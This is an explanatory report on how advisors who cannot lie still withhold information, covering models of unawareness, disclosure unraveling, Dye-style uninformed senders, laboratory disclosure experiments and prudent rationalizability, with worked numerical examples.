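# Awareness of unawareness as a defense against selective advisors

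## Advisors who choose what to reveal, and receivers who do not know what is missing

Selective advice contains no falsehood but leaves out what would hurt the advisor's interest. A broker who praises a fund without mentioning its exit fee gives selective advice, and so does a builder who doesn't mention a cheaper way to do the job. The advisor is better informed and reports to the receiver, who then decides. Economists also call the advisor a sender, expert, agent or seller, and the receiver a principal, investor or buyer.

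The standard economic theory of advice assumes that the receiver can list every possibility the advisor might know about, even though she doesn't know which are true. Computer scientists in the late 1980s, and economists after them, began to build models in which some possibilities have never occurred to a person. The receiver in this report falls between these two cases. She knows she hasn't thought of everything, and her advisor can choose which of the missing possibilities to mention.

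Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, observes that people go to a doctor partly because she may know of diseases or treatments they have never heard of, and to a lawyer because he may suggest a step they had not thought of. This difference in awareness also lets the advisor choose what to reveal.

What an advisor reveals depends on what he stands to gain. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, model a buyer, such as a government ordering a new weapon system, who has not thought of every cost level a contractor might have. Before she makes an offer, the contractor may tell her about the levels she has overlooked. If she has overlooked only high costs, every contractor with such costs tells her, because otherwise she would offer him nothing worth accepting. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells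 her, because learning about them would make every contractor look expensive to her.

### Not knowing the answer, and not having the question

Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to having it in mind and being uncertain about it. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, a survey of the field, describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and illustrates it with the sale of a firm. The shares are worth $100 each. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off that value, though he cannot tell whether anyone will bring it. The buyer has never conceived of the lawsuit. The owner is therefore uncertain and the buyer is unaware. She does not think the lawsuit unlikely; she has no opinion about it. (The example also runs the other way, as the buyer knows of a possible innovation worth an extra $20 a share, which the owner has not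 conceived of. Who is better informed can depend on the subject.)

Now suppose the buyer reflects that the owner has run this firm for years and surely knows of things affecting its value that have never crossed her mind. She still cannot name the lawsuit, but she has acquired awareness of unawareness, sometimes called introspective unawareness: she knows that there are possibilities she has not conceived of, without knowing which. She can know this without contradiction. As Schipper points out, she could not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit in particular, because that would require having the lawsuit in mind. He gives the example of a German who hears an Inuit speaker use a word for a kind of snow. The listener cannot tell what the statement is about, or even that it is about snow, but he realizes that it makes sense to others. In a weaker form of awareness of unawareness, a person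 merely considers it possible that she has missed something.

*Now that you mention it* (Franke and de Jager, 2008), a paper on how conversation changes what people attend to, uses a nursery-rhyme story to show one person going through these conditions. Little Bo Peep has lost her keys. She looks in her pockets, on the nail behind the door and beside the telephone, the only places she can think of, then gives up and sits on the sofa. The car has not occurred to her. If she had given it even a small probability, she would have checked it, so she isn't just treating it as unlikely. After finding nothing in the three places, she has good grounds to conclude that she has overlooked somewhere. This conclusion is correct but doesn't help her, because she still doesn't know where to look. She gets up only when Jack Horner asks whether she left the keys in the car.

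Bo Peep's case is mild because she knows about cars and hadn't thought of hers. Economists usually mean a deeper kind of unawareness, in which the possibility lies outside anything the person has learned. Her trouble on the sofa also arises in those cases.

The three conditions differ in what the receiver can ask. A buyer who is uncertain about lawsuits can ask whether anyone is about to sue, and can treat an evasive answer as a bad sign. Economists call the reasoning that follows from this suspicion unraveling, and under the right conditions it forces nearly every advisor to disclose what he knows. A buyer who is unaware of lawsuits does not think to ask about them. A buyer who is aware of her unawareness can ask whether there is anything else she should know, but the advisor can answer with something true and harmless, and she cannot tell that he has left out something important.

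### Lying, leaving out and bringing up

A business owner who has received a lawyers' letter threatening legal action is lying if he denies the threat, but not if he talks accurately about his order book and never mentions the letter. Anyone who comes across a fact that contradicts a lie can expose it, whereas an omission contradicts nothing, and a receiver who has never conceived of the missing item will not notice that it is missing.

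Theorists separate lying from omission by fixing the rules of communication in advance. Under cheap talk, messages are free and nobody can check them, so the advisor can say anything. Under verifiable disclosure, he can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Audited accounts and laboratory certificates come close to this. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) uses a version in which a seller certifies that the quality of a good falls within some range. The range must include the true quality, but the seller may make it so wide that the certificate is uninformative. Verifiable disclosure is the natural setting for studying selective advice because it rules out lies and leaves only omission. It is also more favorable to the receiver than cheap talk, so if she cannot protect herself there, she is unlikely to do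 better when the advisor can also lie.

Unawareness adds a kind of message that neither category describes well: a revelation, which brings a new possibility to the receiver's mind, whether or not it also reports a fact. Jack's question about the car reports no fact. Franke and de Jager note that a television advertisement for key chains or a passing motorist sounding his horn could have had the same effect on Bo Peep. When a message both raises a possibility and reports a fact, Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, treat it as two steps. The listener first becomes aware of a claim and then learns that it is true. The first step can matter without the second. In their example, a mathematician hears of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and changes his methods of proof without learning anything about whether it is true.

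Heifetz and colleagues show the same thing in a second example, a market where a good has two dimensions of quality and the buyer has thought of only one. The seller can present a certificate stating that the good has either the better or the worse level on the second dimension. This rules nothing out, but it makes the buyer aware of the second dimension, and the buyer can then start to wonder why the seller did not say which level it was. A seller with something to hide on that dimension therefore has reason not to mention it at all, even in a vague but true statement.

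Revelations can also change opinions on matters they do not mention. Halpern and Piermont imagine someone who sees another person act oddly and concludes that the other is irrational. He then becomes aware of a new consideration. Even before he knows whether it applies, he realizes that he did not fully understand the situation, and he becomes more willing to believe that the other person had reasons. A receiver may react to an advisor in the same way. The reaction need not be hostile, since discovering how much she had overlooked may lead her to trust the advisor more.

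Much then depends on why the receiver thinks the advisor spoke. In another of Franke and de Jager's stories, Farmer Pickles wants to bake a cake but has no eggs, and his friend Bob, an expert baker, asks whether he has thought of shortbread. Pickles has not, and does not know whether shortbread needs eggs. He infers that it doesn't, because he believes Bob is trying to help, knows his recipes, and would not suggest something useless. This inference depends on Bob's goodwill. If Bob sold shortbread tins, his suggestion would still make Pickles think of shortbread, but it would give him much less reason to believe he could make it without eggs.

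### Missing facts and missing options

Another difference is that the lawsuit is a fact relevant to an option the buyer already knows about (buying the firm), while shortbread is itself an option. A receiver can be unaware of either, and an advisor may want to reveal one and hide the other.

Piermont (2023) gives an example of this in *Iterated Revelation*. An investor must choose among three assets, here called A, B and C. Their value to her depends on whether the exchange rate turns out favorable or unfavorable, and the two are equally likely. Her broker has his own ranking of the assets, perhaps because of commissions, and it does not depend on the exchange rate.

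| Asset | Investor, favorable rate | Investor, unfavorable rate | Investor, average | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose first that the investor knows of all three assets but has never thought about exchange rates. She cannot make her choice depend on something she has not conceived of, so she picks B, the asset with the best average payoff. She expects 3 and the broker gets 2. If he told her about exchange rates, she would hold A when the rate is favorable and B when it is not. Her expected payoff would rise to 5 and his would fall to 1, so he hides the fact that exchange rates matter.

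Suppose next that the investor has also never heard of asset B. Without advice, she picks A, which gives her 2 and the broker nothing, so he now has a reason to speak. He would get 1 by telling her everything, but he gets 2 by telling her about B and leaving out exchange rates, so he does that. His advice is true and raises her payoff from 2 to 3, though full advice would have given her 5. Selective advice can be much better than no advice, which is one reason why refusing to listen is a poor general remedy.

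In the example, Piermont assumes that the investor knows each asset's average value but not what makes it vary, so her ignorance stops her from fine-tuning her choice but does not mislead her about what she is buying. The buyer of the firm is worse off because she values the shares without considering the lawsuit, and her valuation is wrong if someone brings it. A defense has to give both kinds of receiver better advice, but it also has to protect those who misjudge average values from the option that looks best, because they may be overvaluing it.

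### An illustration with two options

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the harsher case. A receiver chooses between a safe option, worth 50 to her, and an option that the advisor recommends. The recommended option looks worth 70, and it is, unless it has a certain drawback that makes it worth 0. The advisor knows whether the drawback exists and has not mentioned it. He gains if she follows the recommendation.

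| | No drawback | Drawback exists |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 50 | 50 |
| Recommended option | 70 | 0 |

An outside observer can draw up this table, but the receiver can do so only if she is merely uncertain about the drawback. If she is unaware of it, her table has only the column with 50 and 70, and she takes the recommended option without hesitation. If she is aware of her unawareness, she has the same column but suspects that others are missing, though she cannot label them and does not know that one contains a 0.

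Does knowing that her picture is incomplete change what the advisor reveals, what the receiver chooses, or neither?

The receiver's suspicion would be more valuable if it changed what the advisor reveals, because she would then be better informed. If the drawback exists, mentioning it will probably lose him the sale, so he has a reason to mention it only if her suspicion means that silence would also lose him the sale or lead to something worse. If the drawback does not exist, he might like to say so, but denying it would bring it to her mind.

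The receiver can change her choice even if the advisor tells her nothing more. She can take the 50 because she suspects she has not heard everything, and still not know what is missing. She then avoids the 0 when the drawback is real but misses the 70 when it is not. A defense can affect only her choice or only what the advisor reveals. For example, a receiver who discounts every recommendation by the same amount, whatever the advisor says, may well choose differently, but she gives him no reason to say more.

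The answer may also be neither. From her suspicion alone, she cannot tell how much to subtract from the 70, or even whether the unmentioned drawback belongs to the recommended option or the safe one.

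## How assuming the worst forces disclosure when the receiver knows what to ask

A receiver who knows which fact her advisor has left out can take his silence as a sign that the fact is unfavorable, instead of just discounting his recommendation by a guessed amount. An advisor with good news who expects this will prove his news so that she doesn't assume it is worse. An advisor with slightly worse news then has the same reason to disclose, and the reasoning repeats for progressively worse news. This process, called unraveling, can end with every advisor disclosing except the one with the worst news, for whom disclosing makes no difference.

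Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller cannot put a false number on the label, but he can leave the box unlabeled or write something vague. A buyer who reads "at least six" concludes that the box holds exactly six, because with seven apples the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. A seller who understands this writes the true number.

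Grossman chose a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, so that neither competition nor reputation would push the seller to be open. He wanted to know what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. In this setting the disclosure law would add nothing, because buyers' suspicion already forces the seller to disclose.

### The argument with four qualities

Suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the receiver pays whatever she expects the quality to be. The advisor knows the quality, can prove it at no cost, and wants the highest price. If no advisor ever said anything, she would learn nothing from silence and would pay the average, 2.5. But an advisor whose product has quality 3 or 4 could get a higher price by proving it.

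| Qualities still silent | Price after silence | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Once senders with qualities 3 and 4 disclose, only those with qualities 1 and 2 stay silent, so silence is worth 1.5. The sender with quality 2 then discloses too, which leaves silence worth 1. Both parties can work through these rounds in their heads, so the receiver pays 1 for silence from the start.

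*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves the result without any rounds. In equilibrium, each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the receiver's conclusions fit the advisor's actual behavior. An advisor can always get the true value of his product by proving it, so in equilibrium no advisor gets less. The receiver's estimates are also right on average, so the prices she pays must average 2.5, the same as the qualities. Since the averages are equal and no price is below the true value, no price can be above it either. Each advisor gets exactly what his product is worth, and the receiver has learned everything that matters to her. The proof relies on her being right on average about silent advisors, because if she overestimates them, some advisors can gain by keeping quiet.

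In Milgrom's own model, a salesman holds a known number of pieces of data about his product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He can conceal any of the data or report them as vaguely as he likes, but he cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the least favorable data that fit whatever he reports, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism." The salesman's best response is full disclosure.

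Milgrom also considers a buyer who decides in advance to ignore the salesman. The salesman then has no reason to say anything useful, and she loses nothing by ignoring him, so neither can do better by changing course alone. Milgrom rejects this outcome as unnatural because it requires the buyer to disregard even precise, relevant proof. An extremely skeptical buyer, by contrast, responds to every piece of evidence and assumes the worst only about what the salesman leaves out.

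The buyer can remain skeptical even if she has no time to hear everything. In a variation of the model, she can take in only some of the salesman's data, and he reports the most favorable pieces. She assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one he reported, so his selection does not fool her, though she does not learn everything. But to reason this way, she needs to know how many pieces of data there are and what each measures.

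### What the receiver has to know

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that, contrary to common belief, a decision-maker may not need competing advisors to get at the truth. If she thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and the advisors' preferences, she can get all the relevant information from one self-interested advisor. The four-quality example takes much of this knowledge for granted.

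The receiver knows what to ask. Apple buyers, for example, know that the number of apples in a box is what matters, and that it lies between zero and 100. They can therefore assume that an unlabeled box holds zero apples. Without a lower limit, they could not assume the worst, because they would not know what the worst was.

She also knows the advisor has the answer. If apple sellers sometimes bought sealed boxes from a wholesaler and never looked inside, a missing label might mean only that the seller didn't know what to write.

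The receiver can tell which answer is the "worst" because she knows which way the advisor leans. If an appraiser declines to say what a house is worth, his silence suggests a low value if the seller hired him and a high value if the buyer did. Now suppose the receiver cannot tell which way the advisor leans. In the four-quality example, let half the advisors secretly want a low price, whatever the quality, and let each advisor either prove the exact quality or say nothing. Those who want a high price stay silent when the quality is 1 or 2, and those who want a low price stay silent when it is 3 or 4. The average quality when an advisor is silent is then 2.5, the same as the receiver's initial estimate. Half of all advisors withhold what they know, and the receiver's reasoning cannot make them disclose it.

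Finally, the advisor must be able to prove the truth. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2026) relaxes this requirement by studying an advisor who investigates in secret and can misreport his findings to a limited degree. The receiver is as skeptical as possible about the advisor's claims and still learns everything the advisor discovered.

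Grossman's seller can offer a warranty when proof is impossible. A car's build quality is hard to describe or verify, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down. If bad cars break down more often, buyers treat anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead them. A buyer with a full warranty does not need to know what might go wrong with the engine, but she must be able to say what counts as a breakdown.

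Unraveling also depends on two features of the situation. One is that disclosure costs little or nothing. Suppose that proving the quality costs the advisor 0.6 in the four-quality example. An advisor with quality 4 still discloses, because he nets 3.4 instead of the 2.5 he would get by staying silent. The payoff from silence then falls to 2, so an advisor with quality 3 discloses for a net 2.4, and the payoff from silence falls to 1.5. An advisor with quality 2 would net only 1.4 by disclosing, so he stays silent, and the receiver cannot distinguish him from an advisor with quality 1. However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive a moderate cost if disastrous outcomes are common enough, because advisors will then pay to avoid being mistaken for a disaster.

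The other feature is that the receiver can adjust her response finely. A buyer who can pay 2.4 instead of 2.5 rewards every small improvement in the news, but many receivers can only accept or refuse. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies receivers with a short list of possible actions. In one example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer wants a product on its own if its expected quality is at least 1/2, and wants it bundled with an add-on if its expected quality is at least 3/4. When the seller profits only from the bundle, sellers with quality above 1/2 can all prove just that and no more. Their average quality is 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle. A seller with quality 0.9 has no reason to prove it, because the buyer is already buying as much as she can. Because he doesn't, sellers with quality between 1/2 and 3/4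 can also sell the add-on, which the buyer would refuse if she knew their quality.

Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in these games, and it is the best one for the receiver. It occurs if advisors expect her to read every vague statement in the least favorable way. But when the choice of actions is limited, advisors may not expect this, and the same game also has equilibria in which they withhold a great deal.

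### An advisor who may not know

A model can drop the assumption that the advisor has the answer and still assume that the receiver knows the question. Dye (1985), followed by Jung and Kwon (1988), studied an advisor who may have no information and cannot prove that he has none. For example, a firm can show an inspector the results of a safety test but can hardly prove that it never ran one. An advisor with bad news can therefore hide it by pretending to be uninformed.

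Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the advisor knows it with probability q. Let x be the price the receiver pays after silence. An informed advisor discloses if quality is above x and stays silent if it is below, so x is also the disclosure threshold.

Silence can come from two kinds of advisor. With probability 1 − q he knows nothing, and his product is worth 1/2 on average. With probability q·x he is informed but has a quality below x, and his product is worth x/2 on average. The receiver pays the average over both kinds:

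x = [(1 − q)/2 + q·x²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q·x]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

q·x²/2 + (1 − q)·x − (1 − q)/2 = 0

At q = 0.5, the solution is about 0.414. An informed advisor with quality 0.4 therefore stays silent, and the receiver values silent advisors at 0.414 even though she knows that some of them are withholding what they know. A lower value would underestimate silent advisors on average, because many of them are uninformed.

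| Probability q that the advisor is informed | Price after silence, x | Chance that a silent advisor is hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.487 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.414 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.240 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 90% |

As q approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and full unraveling returns, but slowly. Even when 99 advisors in 100 are informed, those with the worst 9 percent of products can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

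Jung and Kwon's general condition, which Bertomeu and colleagues extend to include a cost of disclosure, shows who pays for this. For the case worked out here, with no such cost, it becomes:

(1 − q)·(1/2 − x) = q·x²/2

The left side is the amount by which the receiver underpays advisors who know nothing, and the right side is the amount by which she overpays those hiding bad news. The two are equal, so she breaks even on average, and the honest but uninformed advisors lose what the concealing advisors gain.

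To break even, the receiver needs a number for q, and a general sense that advisors sometimes hide things is not enough. Suppose she puts q at 0.5 when it is really 0.9, and advisors know this. She pays 0.414 for a product when its advisor is silent, so every informed advisor whose product is worth less than that keeps quiet, and the products with silent advisors turn out to be worth only about 0.269 on average. If she instead uses 0.9 when q is really 0.5, she offers 0.240 for products worth about 0.426 on average, and may lose good deals.

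She could also refuse to estimate q and assume that every silent advisor's product is worth zero. Every informed advisor would still disclose, leaving only the uninformed ones silent. Their products are worth 0.5 on average, so her assumption would be wrong about nearly all of them. Assuming the worst is accurate only when she is sure that the advisor has the answer.

For a familiar question, a receiver may be able to estimate from experience how likely it is that disclosure is impossible. Bertomeu and colleagues treat Dye's problem as a special case of random disclosure costs, in which the cost is either zero or so high that disclosure is impossible. They estimate a random-cost model from a sample of earnings forecasts that company managers chose to publish. The estimation works because managers have had many chances to publish or withhold the same kind of information. A receiver who doesn't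 know what is missing has no such record to consult, because she can't tell which past cases were similar.

Advisors may also differ in how much evidence they have. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money for a while before it opens to outside investors. The investors do not know when trading began, so the manager can leave out the early weeks and show only recent returns. However long a record he shows, they will always have some suspicion that it is incomplete. They know what kind of evidence may be missing (weeks of low returns), but not how much.

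Investors' skepticism still affects what managers disclose. If managers always started their records at the most flattering date, investors would think so poorly of very short records that some managers would do better to show more. In Jiang's equilibrium, managers may disclose early losses that they could have left out, and investors do not think less of them for it. When two starting dates make the record look equally good, the manager goes back at least to the earlier one, because a longer record distinguishes his fund from those that don't have one.

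### How skeptical people are when they know the question

Economists have tested unraveling in laboratories, usually in games that give the receiver every advantage she has in the theory. The sender cannot lie. The receiver knows the range of possible answers and how likely each one is, and she knows that the sender has the answer and wants her to guess high.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) designed the game that several later experiments use. The sender sees a secret number and either reveals it or says nothing, and the receiver then guesses it. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is closer to the secret number. In theory, she should guess the lowest possible number after silence. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and receivers guessed too high after silence, partly ignoring the connection between what a sender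 knew and whether he spoke.

In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) repeated this game with 60 students at the University of Maryland. Another 60 students there played a version in which the sender had two secret numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. In both versions, the numbers ran from 1 to 5. Students kept the same role for 50 rounds, met a random partner in each round and received no feedback until the end.

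| Secret number | Revealed, one-number game | Revealed, two-number game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| All | 57.2% | 65.0% |

Given these rates, the average withheld number in the one-number game was about 1.8. After silence, receivers guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, almost as if they had learned nothing from it. A sender with a 2 therefore gained by hiding it. Under the payoff formula, a guess of 3 earned him about 57 points, while revealing the 2 and getting an accurate guess would have earned him about 17.

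Farina and Leccese expected a second number to make receivers more suspicious of silence. When a job candidate proves one skill and is silent about another, the gap is easier to see than when he is silent about the only skill in question. Senders expected more suspicion too. Those in the two-number game predicted lower guesses after silence when asked, and they revealed their 1s and 2s about twice as often. But receivers were no more suspicious than in the one-number game, and their guesses after silence stayed close to 3. The extra disclosure came entirely from skepticism that senders wrongly expected. An advisor responds to the suspicion he expects, so a receiver can benefit from seeming skeptical even if she isn't. This benefit may not last once advisors learn how receivers actually respond, which the students in this experiment had no chance to do.

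Farina and Leccese connect their results to other experiments on selection neglect, including one by Enke (2020). Selection neglect is the tendency to draw conclusions from the information people see without allowing for how it was chosen. The receivers in these disclosure games made this mistake even though the instructions had told them that the sender chose what to disclose.

In an experiment at the University of Nottingham, Montero and Sheth (*Naivety about hidden information*, 2019) tried two ways of making receivers more skeptical. Each sender faced two receivers over 30 rounds. In one treatment, the receivers could chat by computer for up to a minute before guessing separately. In another, the instructions described the sender as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating, and the receivers as customers. Someone who finds an abstract number game puzzling might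 still be wary of a restaurant that does not show its rating.

Neither change had a statistically significant effect on the guesses. In all three treatments, including the baseline, many senders with numbers above 1 stayed silent, and receivers overestimated the hidden numbers. The restaurant story led senders to expect lower guesses but did not noticeably change how much they disclosed overall. Montero and Sheth also let receivers guess halfway between whole numbers, to rule out an equilibrium in which senders with 1 and 2 both stay silent and the receiver guesses 2. The silence they observed therefore did not result from giving receivers too few possible guesses.

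Senders' own choices also kept disclosure incomplete. Montero and Sheth found that senders with middling numbers would have earned more by disclosing more often, given how receivers guessed. Disclosure was also incomplete in an earlier experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, even though a computer played the receiver, so naive guessing could not have encouraged anyone to hide information.

The same three economists offer an explanation in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning* (2025). In the four-quality example, an advisor with quality 4 only has to notice that 4 is above the average. An advisor with quality 2 has to foresee that those with 3 and 4 will speak, and that the price for those who stay silent will then fall below 2. Many people do not reason that many steps ahead. Benndorf and colleagues made the task easier by having participants decide in sequence instead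 of all at once, and by lowering the cost of disclosure. Each change increased disclosure on its own, and with both, nearly everyone disclosed. A model of people who reason only a few steps ahead fitted the results well.

Experience also increases disclosure. Jin, Luca and Martin found that disclosure rose over time when they told participants after each round what had happened, and that it became nearly complete when participants also switched between the two roles. Naive guessing is therefore most likely to persist in the experiments without feedback, including those in Maryland and Nottingham. Farina and Leccese cite field studies of food labels and restaurant hygiene cards in which sellers withheld information, and one of the American streetcar industry in the 1890s in which disclosure increased as people learned.

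Receivers in the laboratory improved with feedback because the experimenters showed them the hidden number after they guessed. A customer who never learns what an advisor left out gets no such feedback, however often she follows his advice.

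## Why the argument breaks when the receiver cannot name what is missing

The students who guessed too high after silence could see that a number was missing. But if a buyer has never heard of exit fees and her broker doesn't mention them, his advice looks complete to her, so the omission gives her no reason to be suspicious.

*Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) distinguishes disclosing facts about a characteristic bidders already have in mind from making them aware of a new one. In these auctions, the seller does best to disclose everything about the characteristics all bidders know of, but he faces a trade-off over whether to mention new ones. Unraveling does not pressure him to mention them, because it requires a receiver who can reason about what she has not heard.

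### Players who see different games

Game theorists usually describe a game with a tree, a diagram whose branches are the moves open to each player and the events left to chance. An ordinary game has one tree, and every player knows all its branches, though she may not know which one she is on. Heifetz and colleagues use a family of trees instead. The largest contains everything that can actually happen, and the smaller ones lack some of its branches. At every point where a player moves, the model specifies which tree she has in mind.

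A seller who knows about a special feature of his product has the large game tree in mind. He also knows that the buyer has a smaller one, without the feature, and he can work out how she will reason inside it. She thinks the smaller tree is the whole game and assumes that he does too. If he mentions the feature, she switches to the large tree, where she can also see the messages he might have sent instead.

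Heifetz and colleagues analyze these games with a reasoning procedure they propose, called prudent rationalizability, instead of looking for an equilibrium. Equilibrium requires correct expectations, which usually come from having seen similar games before. A buyer who discovered a feature one minute ago cannot have learned from experience how sellers who know about it behave, so she has to work it out by reasoning.

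The procedure starts with a list of every strategy each player could follow, where a strategy specifies a move for every point at which the player might have to choose. It then removes each strategy that is not a best response to any prudent belief about the other players. A belief is prudent if it gives some probability, however small, to every strategy of the other players that is still on the list and could have led to the point the player has reached. The procedure repeats this with the shorter lists until no more strategies can be removed.

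When everyone is fully aware, this leads to full disclosure. Take the product with quality 1, 2, 3 or 4 again, and suppose the buyer chooses how much to buy and wants more when quality is higher. The seller can certify any range that contains the true quality. If he proves quality 4, she buys the amount that suits it. If he certifies "3 or 4", she might sensibly buy that amount or less, depending on what she believes about him. A prudent seller with quality 4 gives some weight to all of these responses, so he prefers to prove his quality. A buyer who has followed his reasoning knows that "3 or 4" cannot come from a seller with quality 4, so she buys the amount that suits 3. Sellers with quality 3 then have the same reason to rule out anything lower, and the argument continues down to 1.

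The buyer treats every certificate as if it showed the lowest quality in its range, as Milgrom's skeptical buyer does, but her skepticism follows from prudence and doesn't have to be assumed. Without the rule about beliefs, she might decide that "3 or 4" always means 4, and a seller who expected this would not need to prove anything.

Heifetz and colleagues quote an anonymous reviewer who thought caution was even more natural when players may be unaware, since an opponent's move could make sense for reasons that are not yet clear. Their procedure captures only part of this idea. A prudent buyer gives some weight to every strategy in the game tree she has in mind, but that tree does not include features she has never conceived of, so she can miss them even if she rules nothing out.

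### Silence about an unknown feature

Heifetz and colleagues show this with an example in which a good has either low or high quality and may also have a special feature. The feature improves a high-quality good and spoils a low-quality one. A fully informed buyer would buy the least of a low-quality good with the feature, and progressively more of a low-quality good without it, a high-quality good without it, and a high-quality good with it. The actual buyer knows about quality but has never thought of the feature, so she values the good as if it lacked the feature.

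If a good has the feature and its quality is high, the seller tells the buyer about both, because she then buys the largest amount. If the good has the feature but its quality is low, the seller doesn't mention the feature. The buyer knows to ask about quality, so her skepticism still lets her work out that it is low. But she doesn't know to ask about the feature, so she buys the amount that suits a low-quality good without it, which is too much. Even a vague mention of the feature would reduce the seller's sales, because a prudent buyer would then assume the worst about it.

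So sellers do reveal unknown features when they gain directly from doing so. In Francetich and Schipper's model, contractors with unexpectedly high costs speak up for the same reason, not because the government suspects anything. Skepticism matters for features the seller would rather not reveal, and it fails for those features.

An advisor often addresses aware and unaware people at the same time. Li, Peitz and Zhao study a firm that advertises to consumers, some of whom are unaware of a possible adverse effect of its product. The firm does not want to inform these consumers. When it can aim its messages more precisely, it discloses more overall, because it can reach those who already know about the effect without alerting the others. More disclosure may therefore not help the unaware consumers, who need it most.

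A receiver can learn a good deal when an advisor raises a new possibility, even though she learns nothing when he does not. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of a game by Ozbay (2007), in which an announcer and a decision-maker have the same interests. The decision-maker thinks only one state of the world is possible, and in that state "left" is the best choice for both of them. The announcer, who knows how likely each state really is, brings up a second state in which "middle" would be best. She reasons that if the original state were certain, he would have kept quiet, because she was already going to choose "left". She concludes that the second state is at least a real possibility and switches to "middle". She can reason this way because, once he has spoken, she can imagine him keeping quiet, whereas if he had kept quiet, she could not have imagined what he might have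 said.

### A rating the customer has never heard of

Halpern and Piermont study a similar problem with restaurants. Health inspectors grade every restaurant from A to F, and each restaurant may put its grade in the window. Customers who know about the grades treat a bare window as a bad sign, so every restaurant except perhaps the worst displays its grade. Customers who have never heard of the grades don't notice that anything is missing from the window.

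In a worked example, a restaurant has one of three qualities, worth 1, 2 or 3 to the customer, and each quality has its own grade. She starts with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so she expects a meal to be worth 7/4. A restaurant with quality 1 has no reason to post its grade, and a restaurant with quality 3 always posts it. A restaurant with quality 2 is better than she expects but may still hide its grade. If it posts the grade and she understands the scale, she will pay 2. But she has only just discovered that grades exist, and may conclude only that this one is not the top grade. Since she considers quality 1 twice as likely as quality 2, she would then pay 4/3, which is less than the 7/4 she originally expected a meal to be worth.

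Suppose the restaurant has to set one price for everyone. If it posts the grade and charges 2, it sells only to customers who understand the scale. With no grade in the window, it could sell to everyone at 7/4, so posting brings in more only if more than seven in eight customers understand the scale. If restaurants with qualities 1 and 2 both stay silent, customers pay 7/4 for meals worth 4/3 on average.

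Unraveling fails here because Halpern and Piermont assume that a window with nothing posted leaves the customer's beliefs unchanged. This is hard to dispute if she thinks she knows everything relevant about restaurants, but the customer in the worked example is aware of her unawareness. Her picture of the world contains vague stand-ins for ratings that she cannot name but believes the restaurant knows. A different assumption would have let her wonder why the restaurant had not mentioned whatever it knew.

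If she suspects that restaurants receive some kind of official grade, she can ask for it and treat a refusal as bad news, even if she doesn't know who awards the grades or that they run from A to F. She can use a description instead of a name as long as she can tell when the restaurant has answered. She can tell if she asks for "your official grade, if you have one," but not if she asks for "anything else I ought to know."

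### A suspicion that no answer can settle

An advisor can end a receiver's suspicion about a definite question by answering it, but he cannot end a general suspicion that something is missing. This claim and the argument below are inferences from the models above, not theorems in any of them. The advisor can prove every fact he mentions. To prove that he has left nothing out, he would have to go through every possibility that bears on her choice, including those she has never conceived of, and she could not check that his list was complete. He can say that he has told her everything, but so can an advisor who is hiding something. He may not know whether it is true, because advisors have blind spots too. In Schipper's example of the firm with the possible lawsuit, the owner had never thought of an innovation that the buyer knew about.

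Her suspicion therefore falls on an advisor who has told her everything as heavily as on one who has not. Let v be what the recommended option is worth according to everything she has heard, and let d be the amount she deducts for what she may not have heard. She values the option at v − d. Now suppose that the advisor is hiding a drawback that would lower v by c:

- if he keeps quiet, she values the option at v − d
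- if he confesses, she values it at v − c − d

If the advisor tells the receiver what she is missing, her valuation falls by c, whatever the size of her deduction d. A larger deduction therefore makes her harder to persuade but gives him no reason to tell her more.

The receiver in the earlier example chooses between a safe option worth 50 and a recommended one that looks worth 70 but is worth 0 if it has a certain drawback. If she deducts 15, she values the recommended option at 55 and takes it, and she gets 0 if the drawback exists. If she deducts 25, she values it at 45 and refuses it, even when it has no drawback and is worth 70. An advisor with a sound option would gladly prove that it is sound, but he can prove only that it lacks the particular faults he mentions.

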